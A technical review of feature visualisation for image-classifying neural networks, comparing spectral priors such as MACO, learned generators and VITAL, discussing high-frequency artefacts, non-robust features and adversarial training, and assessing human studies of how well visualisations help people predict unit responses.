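*Iterative Tweaking and the Interpretation of Feature Visualization* (Crook, 2021), a post for the research group Explainable Intelligent Systems, developed the objection about how researchers choose their methods. The computer adjusts an image until the unit responds strongly, while the researchers adjust the procedure until the images look intelligible to them, instead of committing to a procedure in advance.

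Crook compares this with the difference between exploratory and confirmatory analysis in psychology. A psychologist who tries many analyses of the same data and keeps the one that gives a significant result has not properly tested a hypothesis. Similarly, feature visualisation researchers try different procedures on the same network and keep one that produces pictures they find intelligible. Such pictures can't confirm that units learn features people can understand, because the researchers would have kept adjusting the procedure if the pictures had been unreadable.

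*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) provides direct evidence of such selection. The researchers tried random combinations of penalty strength, step size and number of steps, and kept the one that gave the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how strongly a neuron responded and how recognisable its picture was, so choosing settings for recognisability was unlikely to also favour higher activation.

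The analogy is limited because a psychologist who picks an analysis to suit one dataset can produce the result they report, whereas a visualisation researcher usually picks one procedure for thousands of units. A general preference for readable pictures can't explain why the shark unit's picture contains a shark. For category logits, the label gives some independent check on the picture's content. The objection is more serious for hidden units, which have no labels, so a researcher who sees a dog's head in the picture has nothing comparable to check it against.

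Crook does not recommend giving up the method. Exploration is a reasonable first step when nobody has a clear hypothesis. A picture selected for intelligibility may show the most intelligible part of what a unit does, but it is a mistake to assume that the unit does nothing else.

### What a generator supplies and what a spectrum supplies

A learned generator is a much stronger prior than a spectrum. Nguyen and colleagues used a generator $G$ that had learned to reconstruct photographs from a list of numbers, called a code. The codes came from fc6, a late layer of CaffeNet, which is an ImageNet classifier. The search adjusts the code $y$ and leaves the pixels to the generator:

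$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\;\big[a(G(y))-\lambda\lVert y\rVert\big]$$

The gradient runs from the unit back through the picture to the code, and the search can find only pictures that $G$ can generate. Many of the results look almost like photographs.

It is hard to tell how much of such a picture comes from the unit. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if the synthesised image for a lawnmower unit contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. The grass would be good evidence if the prior contained no information about lawnmowers, but a generator trained on photographs of lawnmowers on grass may produce grass whether or not the unit responds to it. Fel and colleagues avoided learned generators for this reason.

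Nguyen and colleagues argue that the overall structure of their images comes from the network under study. A generator trained on ImageNet also produced recognisable scenes for a network that classifies places, so it was not just reproducing ImageNet's categories. They also searched the training set for close matches and found no evidence of copying. But changing the generator changed the structure too. Generators that worked from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while the fc6 generator produced coherent objects.

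Image quality also fell when they visualised GoogLeNet, and fell further for a 50-layer ResNet, whose architecture is less like CaffeNet's. They acknowledge that this may instead be because gradients propagate less well through deeper networks. Either way, a viewer comparing the pictures could conclude that the ResNet had learned its categories less precisely than GoogLeNet, although the ResNet classified photographs more accurately.

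A fixed magnitude spectrum can add far less to an image than a generator can. The fc6 code has 4,096 numbers, and a colour image at CaffeNet's input size has about 155,000, so the generator has to fill in most of the detail. MACO optimises the phases, which are about half the numbers that define the image, and the fixed magnitudes contain no information about sharks or grass. The magnitudes can't add a lawn, but they can add blotchy texture where the phases don't affect the unit's activation, and a viewer might mistake some of that texture for fur or water.

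Omission is therefore probably the greater risk for spectral priors, while addition is for generators, although generators can also omit things. Nguyen and colleagues, who compared their generator with an older method that relied on hand-designed priors, report that the generator drew the faces of people and animals poorly.

### What MACO's scores measure

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier parametrisation and with a pixel search, using 500 visualisations of ImageNet categories for each network. Plausibility is the distance between a visualisation and photographs of its category, measured in a network's intermediate layers. FID uses the last layer of Inception v3, another image classifier. Transferability is how often other classifiers assign the visualisation to the intended category. The last column below shows average transferability across the six classifiers.

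| Network visualised | Plausibility distance (lower is better): MACO / Fourier / pixels | FID (lower is better): MACO / Fourier / pixels | Transferability: MACO / Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1,473 / 1,815 / 1,866 | 231 / 250 / 247 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1,097 / 1,817 / 1,920 | 242 / 258 / 269 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1,248 / 1,837 / 1,933 | 313 / 318 / 346 | 91% / 38% |

MACO did best throughout, but the size of its lead depends on the score. It more than doubled transferability on two of the networks, while its FID was only 2% to 8% lower than Fourier's. Of MACO's three sets of images, the ResNetV2 set had the worst FID but the highest transferability. The FID values are rough because 500 images are too few to estimate the covariance of Inception's activations well.

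If we replaced each visualisation with a photograph of its category, the plausibility distance would be small, FID would be close to zero, and the other classifiers would recognise most of the photographs. The photographs would beat MACO on FID and probably on the other scores too, but they would be the same whatever network they were supposed to explain. A method can therefore score well on these measures and still completely fail the test of whether images differ when units differ.

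Transferability comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because an image that other classifiers recognise must contain something typical of the category. But it favours features that networks share. If one network recognised a category by a photographer's watermark, an accurate visualisation would show the watermark, and classifiers that ignored watermarks would probably misclassify the image.

Fel and colleagues concede much of this. They write that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that their scores don't establish that the images help people. They add that an informative visualisation may have to depart from the natural spectrum, for example to reveal a spurious feature, and would then score worse. Something similar may have happened in their own ViT images, which contained phantom objects. They attributed these to the network's indifference to hue and traced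 them to the way such models are trained. If they are right, the phantom objects looked odd but accurately reflected the network.

They also removed MACO's components one after another on FlexiViT. The plausibility values are on a different scale from those above, so they can only be compared within the table.

| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
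| MACO without the mask | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| MACO without the mask or crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| MACO without the mask, crops or noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without augmentations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Dropping the crops and then the noise raised the logit from 5.05 to 8.18 and then to 11.7, but the images became less natural, with FID worsening from 208 to 299 and then to 325. Fel and colleagues call this an inherent trade-off between optimisation and plausibility. The trade-off does not hold across methods, though, since complete MACO had both a higher logit and a better FID than complete Fourier.

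Without the mask, crops or noise, MACO's images still had a natural spectrum, but their FID was slightly worse than that of Fourier without augmentations. On this network, fixing the magnitudes alone did not bring the images closer to photographs in Inception's features. Most of MACO's improvement in FID appeared only with the crops. Crops may work especially well when the magnitudes are fixed, but the experiment can't show this because Fourier used different augmentations.

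### VITAL and the match with real features

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a new image until its activations have the same distribution as those of real reference images, rather than maximising activation. For a category, the references are 50 random photographs from that category. For a hidden neuron, they are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

The matching works channel by channel. Sort a channel's activations over all positions in the image, and let $a_{(k)}(x)$ be the $k$-th smallest. With $N$ references $x_1,\dots,x_N$, VITAL minimises, up to constants,

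$$\sum_{\text{channels}}\sum_k\left(a_{(k)}(x)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_{(k)}(x_n)\right)^2$$

across several layers. Sorting discards the positions, so the image has to contain the right amounts of each feature but can arrange them freely. For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the neuron's response, so that irrelevant background counts for less.

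They compared the methods on category logits in five networks. Accuracy in the table is how often the network under study assigned the image to the intended category. The last column gives the same figure for CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text. Each cell gives the results for Fourier, MACO and VITAL, in that order.

| Network visualised | Accuracy (%) | FID, ResNet50 features | FID, network's own features | CLIP accuracy (%) |
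|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21 / 29 / 99.9 | 422 / 361 / 59 | 422 / 361 / 59 | 7 / 13 / 67 |
| ConvNeXt | 60 / 66 / 99.97 | 454 / 370 / 89 | 60 / 63 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 64 |
| DenseNet121 | 16 / 9 / 99.9 | 410 / 419 / 79 | 1.6 / 1.8 / 0.3 | 5 / 9 / 59 |
| ViT-L-16 | 25 / 44 / 99.8 | 448 / 372 / 128 | 991 / 947 / 126 | 2 / 4 / 68 |
| ViT-L-32 | 17 / 25 / 90 | 332 / 281 / 174 | 1,983 / 2,319 / 147 | 10 / 18 / 56 |

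VITAL's lead is very large, but some of it follows from the method. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last block over all positions and computes its logits as weighted sums of those averages. VITAL matches the image's activations in that block to those of 50 reference photographs of the category. If the match were perfect, each channel average and each logit would equal its mean over the photographs. The image would then be classified correctly whenever the correct category had the highest mean logit. Near-perfect accuracy is therefore to be expected, whether or not the image shows what the unit relies on.

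The same reasoning applies to FID, which uses those channel averages. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with their objective. Their images for five dog breeds fell near the centre of each breed's cluster of photographs, as expected from averaging. When they raised the number of references from 5 to 50, FID worsened from 40 to 59, probably because averages over more photographs vary less than individual photographs do. CLIP's accuracy rose from 58% to 67% over the same range, so one measure of naturalness worsened while the other improved.

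CLIP's score is more independent because CLIP played no part in making the images. VITAL's 67% for ResNet50 is close to the 69% that CLIP achieved on real photographs. However, the references were photographs of the category, so CLIP may be recognising what they contributed. Görgün and colleagues tested this dependence by adding images from outside the category. With 20 of them, CLIP's accuracy fell to 47% and FID rose to 113. The network's own accuracy stayed at 99.9%, even though the picture for the same unit had changed considerably.

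The category images in the table did not use the relevance weights. When Görgün and colleagues applied the weights to "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the visualisation concentrated on the cap and the colour of its spore print. Without the weights, it added the rest of the mushroom. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between what people find interpretable and faithfulness to the model's reasoning.

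Their experiments also compare MACO with Fourier more cleanly than the original benchmark did, because both methods used the same crops and noise and differed only in how they treated the magnitudes. CLIP recognised MACO's images more often for all five networks, usually about twice as often. A fixed spectrum contains no information about categories, so the constraint must have helped the network's category information reach the image in a recognisable form. This is good evidence for the defenders of spectral priors, though recognition remained rare. The FID results are less clear, because MACO did better than Fourier for four of the five networks when measured with ResNet50's features, but for only two when measured with each network's own.

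Absolute scores depend heavily on the implementation. In the benchmark by Fel and colleagues, other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of MACO's images for ResNetV2. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 recognised only 29% of the MACO images made to excite its own logits, and 2% when the images were 1,024 pixels wide. The two studies used different networks, image sizes and optimisers, so the low figures may partly reflect settings that didn't suit MACO.

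Görgün and colleagues tested 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50, comparing each neuron's activation on its visualisations with its activation on the 50 photographs that activated it most. VITAL images produced higher activation than the photographs in about 56% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from a method that imitates those photographs. Fourier images did so in 31% of comparisons and MACO images in 26%. Although the Fourier and MACO methods are meant to maximise activation, their images usually activated the neuron less than its top photographs did, and MACO's magnitude constraint did not help.

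## Whether the suppressed high frequencies are artefacts or real selectivity

A spectral prior does no harm by removing the fine patterns in an unconstrained visualisation if they come only from the search. But if those patterns contribute to the unit's response to photographs, removing them hides part of what the unit does. It is also possible that the unit is sensitive to a fine pattern, but photographs contain too little of it to affect the unit's response.

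### Checkerboards in the gradient

*Feature Visualization* traces at least some of the speckle to two common operations: strided convolution, which moves the filter two or more pixels at a time, and pooling, which merges neighbouring activations into a single number. Both produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, explain the pattern by overlap. Take a single row of pixels and a filter that is 3 pixels wide, moves 2 pixels at a time and has weights of 1, 1, 1. Let the unit be the sum of the filter's outputs, so that it measures little more than overall brightness. The first window covers pixels 0, 1 and 2, the second covers 2, 3 and 4, and the third covers 4, 5 and 6. Pixels 2 and 4 therefore count twice, while pixels 3 and 5 count once. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is

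$$2,\;1,\;2,\;1,\;2,\;1,\;\dots$$

Gradient ascent from a grey row produces stripes one pixel wide, the finest pattern the row can hold. In two dimensions the row and column patterns multiply, so some pixels have four times the gradient of others. A second layer of the same kind changes the row's gradient to 3, 2, 3, 1, repeating every four pixels, so stacked layers also add coarser patterns.

This gradient is correct. Brightening pixel 2 raises the activation twice as much as brightening pixel 3, so the stripes the search finds are a property of the network. But they matter very little, because in the two-dimensional version with one layer, a plain bright image excites the unit 90% as strongly as the best checkerboard with the same energy. A prior that removed the checkerboard would give a better idea of what this unit measures.

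The stripes also depend on the filter's weights. With weights of 1, 2, 1, every pixel has the same slope and the stripes disappear. Networks could learn balanced weights like these, but Odena and colleagues report that image generators, which have the same overlap problem, struggle to do so.

Random shifts help because moving the row by one pixel swaps the 2s and the 1s, so the slope averages 1.5 everywhere. Odena and colleagues showed the effect with DeepDream, an early visualisation program. Its images had severe artefacts when the network stayed at a fixed position and milder ones when the position changed at every step. They suspect that max pooling causes some of the irregular speckle that doesn't form a checkerboard. Max pooling passes on only the largest activation in each window, so it sends the gradient back to only a few pixels.

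In a generative adversarial network, a generator learns to make images by following the gradient of a second network, the discriminator. In one experiment, the generated images had strong artefacts at a two-pixel spacing when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only very mild artefacts when that layer was an ordinary convolution. This is good evidence that strides can put fine patterns into an image, but it doesn't show that they account for all of the speckle in feature visualisations.

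### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Explainable Intelligent Systems question whether photographs lack the fine patterns found in speckle. They rely on *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which argues that networks learn from real patterns in photographs that people don't notice.

Ilyas and colleagues count any function $f$ that turns an image into a number as a feature. For two categories, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst small alteration $\delta$:

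$$\mathbb E\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\;y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is a useful non-robust feature. It helps to classify ordinary photographs, but a tiny change can make it point to the wrong category. To find out whether such features exist, they built a training set whose labels look wrong to a person:

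1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a new category, such as cat.
2. Alter the photograph very slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it a cat. It still looks like a dog.
3. Put it in the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh network on these images alone.
5. Test that network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and Restricted ImageNet, which combines some of ImageNet's categories into nine groups.

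| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new category fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, all the dogs might be relabelled as cats and all the cats as frogs, so a network that learned from the visible animals would get nearly every test photograph wrong. The fresh network got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the alterations. Because the test photographs were unaltered, they must already contain patterns of the same kind.

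Ilyas and colleagues conclude that priors on explanations hide features that the network uses to make predictions. In their view, researchers can't make explanations both readable and faithful without changing the network's training.

For spectral priors, this conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features by how small an alteration reverses them, and they did not measure frequency, so a non-robust feature could be a faint, broad gradation of light. The speckle in a visualisation also may not be made of such features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit them, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. An unconstrained search can exploit both bugs and features.

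How much a visualisation loses when a prior removes a non-robust feature also depends on what that feature is tied to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are entangled with meaningful ones from those that are independent artefacts of the dataset. If a faint texture is entangled with the visible outline of an ear, a picture that keeps the ear may still show most of what the unit detects. If the texture comes from the image compression used for one category of photographs, a prior that removes it could remove the only clue to what the unit detects.

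### How much networks rely on fine detail

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on filtered photographs. Accuracy exceeded 50% on images that kept only high frequencies, which were nearly invisible to people, and 30% on images that kept only the lowest frequencies, which looked like blobs of colour.

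Fine detail carries a lot of information about the category, but much of that information may also be available at coarser scales. A ResNet-50 with a filter that removed everything above 22 cycles in each direction reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for an ordinary one. Training networks on filtered images shows what they can learn from each band, but not which band an ordinary network uses when it has both.

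Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) give more direct examples in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*. They split CIFAR-10 photographs into a coarse part, which looked almost unchanged to people, and a fine part, which was barely visible. For eight photographs, an ordinary ResNet-18 gave the right answer from the fine part and the wrong answer from the coarse part. Because the researchers selected those eight, the examples show that this can happen, but not how often.

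Their other results favour the coarse part. They trained networks on one part alone and tested them on whole photographs, repeating this with different boundaries between the parts. The second column gives results for training on frequencies up to the boundary, and the third for training on those above it.

| Boundary (cycles per picture) | Trained on the coarse part | Trained on the fine part |
|---|---|---|
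| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Guessing would give 10%, so these networks learned almost nothing from fine detail alone that they could apply to whole photographs. The contrast with the 50% that Yin and colleagues obtained is smaller than it looks, because Yin and colleagues tested on filtered images like those used in training. Wang and colleagues restored the coarse content, which their networks had never seen and which may have interfered with their predictions. The datasets and filters also differed.

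Removing frequencies from the input of a network already trained on unfiltered photographs is a better test of which frequencies it uses. Wang and colleagues did this with RetinaNet, which locates objects in photographs. Its mean average precision was 35.6% on unfiltered photographs, 27.5% without frequencies above 128 cycles, and 10.7% with only those frequencies. The network evidently used some fine detail, although people might also miss small objects in the blurred photographs.

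Yin and colleagues added a single wave at a time to photographs, with the same energy at every frequency. Ordinary classifiers made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, the added wave changed a typical pixel by about 7% of the brightness range. In a photograph of ordinary contrast with a one-over-frequency spectrum, a single wave at 30 cycles accounts for a change of only roughly 0.2%, so the test wave was about thirty times stronger than what the classifier would normally receive at that frequency. The errors therefore show which frequencies the classifier can respond to, and these may be very different from the ones it relies on.

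Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient with respect to the input, the same gradient that activation maximisation follows. The frequencies a network was most sensitive to depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so the figures from 2019 are a poor guide to the large vision models in use in 2026. Fel and colleagues found excess fine detail in visualisations of a ViT, which suggests that transformers can also be sensitive to fine detail, but this doesn't measure how much they use it on photographs.

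### Networks trained to resist small alterations

Adversarial training offers a way to separate the network's contribution from the optimiser's. At each training step, the computer finds the small alteration that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

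Here $L_\theta$ is the error and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the alteration. Researchers call a network trained this way robust.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ResNet-50 classifiers trained with and without adversarial examples. They maximised the activations of individual units in the layer before the logits, with no penalty, frequency weights or augmentations. The ordinary network's results often resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out, while the robust network's results contained recognisable features. In the robust network, the same feature appeared whether the search began from noise or a photograph, and it also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

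Both networks had the same architecture and went through the same kind of search, so the optimiser and strides cannot fully explain the unreadable patterns, and the weights must matter too. This is the strongest evidence that the patterns are a property of the network, although the comparison relies on example images rather than a measured spectrum or viewers' predictions.

It is less clear what adversarial training removed. It might have removed useful non-robust features or smoothed the filters so that their overlaps balanced, and either change would make the visualisations cleaner. Wang and colleagues found that robust networks have smoother filters in the first layer, and in the one-row example above, changing the weights from 1, 1, 1 to 1, 2, 1 eliminated the stripes.

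Some evidence suggests that adversarial training removes useful features. In tests by Yin and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs from 96.3% to 87.3%. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that mainly contained features used by a robust network, and a network trained on it in the ordinary way substantially resisted attack. The features in the data therefore affect a network's vulnerability even when the training method stays the same.

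Engstrom and colleagues argue that their visualisations depend entirely on the model, because they added no prior to the search. They also describe adversarial training itself as a prior on what the network learns. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the prior is applied when training the network rather than when generating the visualisation. An unregularised visualisation of an adversarially trained network can be faithful to that network but still be a poor guide to an ordinary one, which may classify photographs using different features.

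When Yin and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, the alterations were spread fairly evenly across frequencies, whereas attacks on a robust network produced alterations mostly at low frequencies, much like photographs. They propose that robust networks may have readable gradients because those gradients, like a spectral preconditioner, favour low frequencies.

But they warn against treating adversarial examples as purely a high-frequency problem. Ordinary networks are vulnerable at nearly every frequency, so an attacker restricted to low-frequency changes should still find errors easily. A spectral prior therefore can't guarantee that a visualisation is free of adversarial patterns, and may just favour lower-frequency ones.

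### What a unit can respond to and what drives it

The weights $g$ of a linear unit determine what it can respond to, but its activation on photographs also depends on how much of each wave the photographs contain. If the magnitudes of these waves fall as $1/f$, a wave of frequency $f$ typically contributes in proportion to $|\hat g|/f$.

A unit that detects brightness at a single pixel is equally sensitive to every frequency. Photographs have about equal energy in each octave, so each octave, from coarse detail to fine, accounts for about the same share of the variation in the unit's activation.

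None of the usual visualisations reliably shows this balance. Without a prior, each octave has four times the energy of the one below it, so fine detail looks far too important. With the $f^2$ penalty, each octave has only a quarter of the energy of the one below it, so fine detail almost disappears. A magnitude constraint of $1/f$ gives every octave equal energy, which is right for this unit, but it would do the same for a unit that ignored fine detail completely.

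The penalised image can be interpreted as an average of many photographs, each weighted by how far it raises or lowers the unit's activation from its usual level. Both have magnitudes proportional to $|\hat g|/f^2$. For the single-pixel detector, this average is a soft glow, because pixels near a bright one tend to be bright too. The glow shows what accompanies activation in photographs, although only one pixel causes it. Researchers turned to synthesis partly to avoid mistaking such correlates for causes, and a strong spectral penalty can bring that confusion back.

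| Visualisation of a linear unit | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No prior, with total energy fixed | Which image excites the unit most? |
| Fourier preconditioner, run to convergence with the same energy limit | Which image excites the unit most? |
| Penalty proportional to $f^2$, or a single plain step with the preconditioner | What tends to accompany activation in photographs? |
| Magnitude constraint | Which arrangement of an average photograph's waves excites the unit most? |

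A researcher can test what drives a unit on photographs by removing a band of frequencies from many photographs and recording how much the unit's activation changes. The RetinaNet test removed bands in this way but measured the whole network's score. Yin and colleagues came closer to individual units by measuring how much added waves changed each layer's output, but a few units can make a whole layer sensitive to fine detail. In a deep network, the effect of removing a band also depends on what else is in the photograph. A unit might need fine fur texture to respond to a distant dog but only the outline to respond to a close-up.

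## Whether visualisations help people predict a unit's response

A visualisation can leave out some of the frequencies that drive a unit and still help people predict how the unit will respond. Researchers have tested how well people make these predictions by showing them visualisations of a unit, then two new images, and asking which of the two excites the unit more, a task where guessing is right 50% of the time.

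### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of this kind on units in the middle of a network. They studied channels in GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and made the visualisations with the software and settings of Olah and colleagues, so a spectral prior shaped all of them.

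In their first experiment, ten people who knew this kind of network worked through 45 channels. The researchers had picked 36 channels at random and nine because they looked easy to interpret. On each trial, the participant saw nine reference images that strongly excited the channel and nine that did the opposite. Between them were two photographs, one from each end of the channel's range of responses to 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The participant chose the one they thought excited the channel, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer.

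Participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline (all ranges here are two standard errors either side). Without references, they did little better than chance. The visualisations therefore helped participants a lot in predicting these channels' responses, but less than a handful of photographs did.

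A second experiment used 80 randomly chosen channels and 23 participants, 13 of whom had no relevant experience. Experts and beginners did about equally well. With the same eighteen reference images per trial, accuracy was 91% for photographs, about the same as in the first experiment, and 72% for synthetic images, ten points lower than before. With a single strongly exciting image, which is how many papers present a visualisation, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthetic images.

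The synthetic images were at a disadvantage because participants had to choose between two photographs, which looked more like the natural reference images. Borowski and colleagues accept this but reply that people want explanations of how units behave on natural images. A more serious problem is that a participant can succeed by matching things that have no effect on the unit. For a channel that responds to footballs, both the reference photographs and the correct answer would contain grass, so someone who wrongly concluded that the channel detects grass would still score well.

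The synthetic images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. When the researchers stopped the search at the activation level that photographs reach, the images had much weaker colours and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

Results varied a lot between individual channels. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine with photographs; for another, these numbers were reversed. One channel in an early layer seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. This was clear from the photographs, but the lines in the synthetic images seemed to run in random directions. Borowski and colleagues suspect that the reward for making the nine images differ and the use of settings untuned for that layer both contributed. The preconditioner's $1/f$ weights are an unlikely cause because they are the same for all orientations.

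### Covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that people could no longer solve by matching the grass.

1. Take a photograph that strongly excites the channel.
2. Cover part of it with a plain square whose sides are 40% as long as the picture's, and record the activation for every possible position of the square.
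3. Keep the version with the lowest activation and the version with the highest.
4. Show both versions next to nine reference images, and ask which one excites the channel more.

Both versions come from the same photograph, so they differ only in what the square hides. If one square hides the ball and the other hides some of the grass, the participant has to know which of the two the channel responds to. This tests causal understanding because the participant has to predict the effect of one change made by the experimenter.

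The researchers tested 50 paid online participants for each type of reference image, using 18 GoogLeNet channels. Accuracy was 60 ± 3% with no references. With synthetic images it was 68 ± 4% in the paper's abstract and 67 ± 4% in its main text. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and partly blurred photographs all gave 66% to 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

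Before this experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the earlier task online with 260 people to check that moving out of the laboratory did not change the result. These experiments let us compare the two tasks.

| Task | Synthetic references | Photographs as references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, laboratory | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Choose between two photographs, online | 65% | 84% | not tested |
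| Choose between two covered versions, online | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Online, photographs led synthetic images by 19 points in the first task but had no lead in the second. We would expect this if much of their advantage came from features that merely accompany the unit's preferred pattern, though the tasks also differed in other ways, including some of the channels. The result gives some support to the original argument for synthesis, that photographs mislead about causes. But synthetic images did no better than photographs in the second task, where only causes mattered, and they added only seven or eight points to what people scored without help.

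Two simple rules came close to that accuracy without any reference images. Choosing the version that leaves the photograph's main object most visible was right 63% of the time, as was choosing the version whose square hides the more uniform patch. Participants who saw synthetic images also agreed less with one another than those who saw photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people are more used to photographs, so different people pick up the same information from them.

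Even a better visualisation might not have raised accuracy on this task. The blurred references were photographs in which only the patch that most excited the channel stayed sharp. They came close to showing participants the cause, yet helped no more than the other references. The two lead researchers took the test themselves and beat the online participants by only 1 to 6 points. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the channel, so some questions may have been too hard for anyone.

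Participants can also do well on this task when the visualisation leaves out the frequencies that drive the unit. The square hides coarse and fine detail together, so they only need to know where in the photograph the important thing is. Suppose a channel responds to the fine texture of fur, and a spectral prior has removed that texture from the visualisation but left the outline of a dog. A viewer would probably choose the version in which the dog is visible and be right, without learning about the texture.

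### MACO against the Fourier method

Fel and colleagues used a similar task in September 2023 to compare their magnitude constraint (MACO) with the Fourier parametrisation. They recruited 191 people online and randomly assigned each to see Fourier visualisations, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or no visualisations. The units were the logits for 19 ImageNet categories in VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. Everyone answered 57 questions, one for each category in each network.

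Their pilot, with 42 people, was too easy. They placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues had, and people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time. The square that lowered the unit's response least had often landed on the background, which made the answer obvious. For the main study, they moved that square onto an object of a different category in the same photograph, or onto a different part of the same object.

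Fel and colleagues excluded 17 of their 191 participants for scoring significantly below chance, which left 174. If all 191 had been guessing, only about six would have scored that low, so some of the 17 had probably misread the question and picked the image that activated the unit less. Fel and colleagues don't say which groups the 17 came from. Zimmermann and colleagues instead set exclusion criteria beforehand, such as failing very easy check questions, and these did not depend on the scores they wanted to compare.

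Fel and colleagues report their results as differences in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The last row of the table follows from the others by subtraction.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Effect on the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no visualisation | 0.92 | × 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against no visualisation | 0.69 | × 2.0 |
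| MACO without mask, against Fourier | 0.66 | × 1.9 |
| MACO with mask, against Fourier | 0.43 | × 1.5 |
| Fourier, against no visualisation | 0.26 | × 1.3 |

The first four differences are statistically significant. If people without visualisations had been right 60% of the time, as in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the Fourier group would have been right about 66% of the time, and the MACO groups 75% with the mask and 79% without it. The mask did not significantly change accuracy, though estimated accuracy was slightly lower with it.

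Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper networks and that the Fourier method does not. The evidence that the Fourier method doesn't help is weak. The standard errors in the other comparisons were all about 0.13, and if the same holds for this comparison, the data are compatible with anything from no benefit to a log-odds difference of about 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the same kind of visualisation raised accuracy from 60% to 67% or 68%, a log-odds difference of 0.30 to 0.35. The two studies differ on whether the benefit of Fourier visualisations is statistically significant, but their estimates of its size are close.

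The claim about deeper networks has another weakness. Participants did worst on the ViT, but that result averages all four groups, including the people who saw no visualisations, so part of the difficulty may lie in the photographs and squares. Fel and colleagues also chose a statistical model in which MACO's advantage is equally large for all three networks, though a model that let the advantage vary fitted almost equally well. The study therefore shows an advantage on average, but gives little evidence about whether it grows or shrinks in newer networks.

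Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) studied the effect of scale more broadly in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collecting more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier for people to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent ones seemed harder.

### When recognising the category is enough

Every unit in Fel and colleagues' study was a category logit, which makes their result hard to interpret. A participant who recognises a peacock in the visualisation can choose the version of the photograph in which more of the peacock is visible, without knowing whether the network relies on the tail, the neck or the colour blue. Knowing the category helps less when both squares cover parts of the same object, but Fel and colleagues don't report how many questions were like this.

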